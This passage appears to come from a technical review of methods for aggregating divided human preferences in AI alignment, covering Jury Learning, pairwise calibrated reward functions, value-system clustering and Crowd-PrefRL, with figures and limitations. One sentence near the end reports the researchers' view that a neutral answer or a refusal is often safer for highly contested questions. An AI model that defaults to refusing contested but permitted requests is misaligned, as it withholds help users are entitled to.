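A common remedy is to pull uncertain estimates towards the average. When people's true scores vary as much as the errors do, the best correction halves each estimate's distance from the average. A person whose true score is 2 points below average will then appear, on average, only 1 point below. This stops the rule from reacting to errors, but it makes the people the rule is meant to find harder to identify, especially those who have given the fewest judgements. Using groups instead of individuals, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, averages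 out some of the error but overlooks anyone who is badly off within a group.

Averaging does not remove a bias that everyone's estimates share, such as the underestimate of strong preferences described earlier.

### Panels of modelled raters

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer choose whose judgements count. The developer fills a jury of, say, 12 seats by specifying jurors' characteristics, such as gender, race or politics. The system draws many juries of real raters who match those characteristics, predicts how each juror would rate a new comment, and averages the ratings within each jury. It outputs the median jury's verdict and reports how often other juries would have decided differently. The result is close to a weighted average in which the developer sets the weights openly by allocating seats.

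The researchers trained the jury model on 107,620 social media comments. Five people had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, and each of the 17,280 raters had judged at least 20 comments. The model combines representations of the comment's text, the rater and the rater's groups, so it can learn how people differ from others in their group. Its predictions for individuals were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.81 when it used only group information about them and 0.90 for a standard classifier that used no information about them. The standard classifier's error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, while the jury model's errors were 0.65 and 0.62.

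For ten-person juries, the error in the average rating fell to 0.27. If the jurors' errors had been independent, it would have fallen to about 0.19. A correlation of roughly 0.1 between jurors' errors would explain the difference, and in that case even an infinitely large jury would be off by about 0.2. This calculation is rough because the ten-person juries judged a different set of comments from the main test.

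Eighteen moderators of online communities then designed juries. Compared with the raters in the dataset, their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 14% of comments. Some of that difference may come from the better model rather than the choice of jurors.

The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose a comment is removed as toxic if its average rating is above 1, and the jury has six members from a group predicted to rate it 0.6 and six from a group predicted to rate it 1.2. The average is 0.9, so the comment stays up. Giving three of the first group's seats to the second raises the average to 1.05, and the comment is removed. This shows a moderator how much the decision depends on the jury's composition, but someone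 still has to justify that composition. The method also needs more than Amir's three votes to model him as a juror.

### Reward functions that divide as people do

A developer can also keep several reward functions that can rank answers differently. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of weighted reward functions whose split on every pair of answers matches the split among people, a property called pairwise calibration. If 60% of raters prefer the shorter answer, functions holding 60% of the weight should score it higher. The developer measures the error as the average squared difference between these two shares, and does not need to know who gave which judgement.

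In principle, a small set of reward functions is enough, however large the population. If we could pick k people at random and copy their reward functions, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4k), as in an opinion poll. With 25 functions, that is at most 0.01, or a gap of about ten percentage points. The proof shows that such a set exists but not how to find it. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known vote shares.

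They also prove that a developer can remove extreme functions without losing much calibration, but this guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. An extreme function must disagree with people's judgements at least twice as often as the best function. In MultiPref, one of their datasets, an average of 63% of raters sided with the majority. The best function would therefore disagree with at least 37% of judgements, and an extreme one would have to disagree with at least 74%. No function can disagree with more than 63%, so there would be no extreme functions to remove.

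The researchers add one function at a time. They train each new function on the difference between the observed split and the split the existing functions predict, then readjust all the weights. They tested sets of up to eight functions, built from Llama 3 8B, on four datasets. With two to four functions, the error was already lower than any single function could achieve by always siding with the majority. The gains levelled off at around six functions.

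On some of the data, two functions can meet that standard without having learned anything. If they always contradict each other and have equal weights, they predict a 50–50 split on every pair. When a share p of raters sides with the majority, the functions' squared error is (p − 0.5)², compared with (1 − p)² for a single function. The two functions therefore have a lower average error whenever p averages less than 75%, as it does in MultiPref (63%) and HelpSteer2 (74%). In PersonalLLM the average is 76%, but the raters are reward models. The best evidence from people comes from Reddit TLDR, where the average is 84%, though that dataset has only 3,217 pairs.

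### Calibration with two or three raters

Few pairs of answers get enough ratings to show how people are truly split between them. If people are split 60–40 and two of them rate the pair, there is a 52% chance that they agree, which makes the pair look unanimous. Halpern and colleagues show that, with n raters per pair, the measured error exceeds the true error by p(1 − p)/n on average, where p is the share of people who prefer one of the answers. For a 60–40 split, the excess is 0.12 with two raters, 0.08 with three and 0.024 with ten.

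This excess is the same for every set of functions, so with enough pairs the best-calibrated set still has the lowest measured error. But with two raters, a set with a true error of 0.01 would appear to have an error of 0.13, and a developer might wrongly conclude that it had learned very little. The developer can correct for this by subtracting a quarter of the rate at which the two raters disagree, which is 0.25 × 48%, or 0.12. The correction does not help with small samples, where chance differences between pairs can hide real differences between sets. The four datasets averaged between 3.5 and ten raters per pair, so the tests do not show how well the method works with two.

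Adding more raters would not make the functions match real groups, because different populations can produce the same pairwise splits. In the earlier example, half of users ranked three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so every pair split 50–50. Two functions, one ranking them B, A, C and the other C, A, B, would be perfectly calibrated, yet they would give people B half the time, even though nobody ranks it first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot rule this out.

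Each function gets its own chatbot, and the researchers suggest three ways to use them. The developer can show or combine all the chatbots' answers, pick the chatbot that suits the user, or choose one at random according to the weights. Random choice keeps creative writing varied, but in content moderation it would mean removing a comment on some days and leaving an identical one up on others. For highly contested questions, the researchers think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

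### Finding groups with different values

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) separates what a value means from how much it matters. Two people may agree on which of two routes is safer and which is faster, but disagree about whether safety matters more than speed. For each pair of behaviours, people say which they prefer overall and which better serves each value. The method learns one score for each value, shared across all people, and sorts people into clusters, each with its own weights on the values and its own policy.

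The researchers judge the clusters by their representativeness and conciseness. Representativeness is the average share of each person's preferences that their cluster predicts correctly. Conciseness is the share of pairs on which the two most similar clusters disagree. The researchers suggest minimising (1 − representativeness)/conciseness. For example, two clusters with a representativeness of 0.90 and a conciseness of 0.40 score 0.25. If a third cluster raised representativeness to 0.92 but lowered conciseness to 0.10, the score would worsen to 0.80, so two clusters would be better.

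The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means, which the researchers defend with the example of medicine. The 21 people who labelled "respectful" behaviour did not agree this closely. If two of them gave respect the same weight but defined it differently, a shared score for respect would misrepresent at least one of them. A developer could check for this, because the method measures how well the shared meanings fit each person. For every comparison, each person must give one answer per value as well as an overall preference, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that new users must supply more data than in methods with user vectors. They tested the method on simulated societies in two artificial environments.

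In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) look for minority groups using only the pattern of agreement between raters. They use a 2014 technique from Parisi and colleagues, which assumes that most raters share a goal and make independent mistakes. Someone who follows that goal 80% of the time has a reliability of 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. Someone who follows the opposite goal equally consistently has a reliability of −0.6. If each option is right equally often, the covariance between two raters' votes is the product of their reliabilities. This is 0.36 for two people with the same goal and −0.36 for two with opposite goals. The method uses these covariances to estimate each rater's reliability, then weights their votes by it.

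In simulated crowds of 7 to 15 raters, who trained virtual robots to walk and run, the weighted vote usually produced better robots than a simple majority vote. The advantage was largest when some raters were much more careless than others. But the same weights work against a minority. A rater with a reliability of −0.6 has a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as a vote for B. This makes sense if they are saboteurs, but not if they want something different. A developer who wants to serve the minority must separate the groups before combining the votes.

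Chhan and colleagues say their evidence that the method can find minorities is preliminary. The method also requires people to judge many of the same pairs. If two raters have only ten pairs in common, chance gives their covariance an error of about 0.3, nearly as large as the 0.36 it is meant to detect. Having many raters helps, but visitors who vote three times on prompts they wrote themselves may have no pairs in common.
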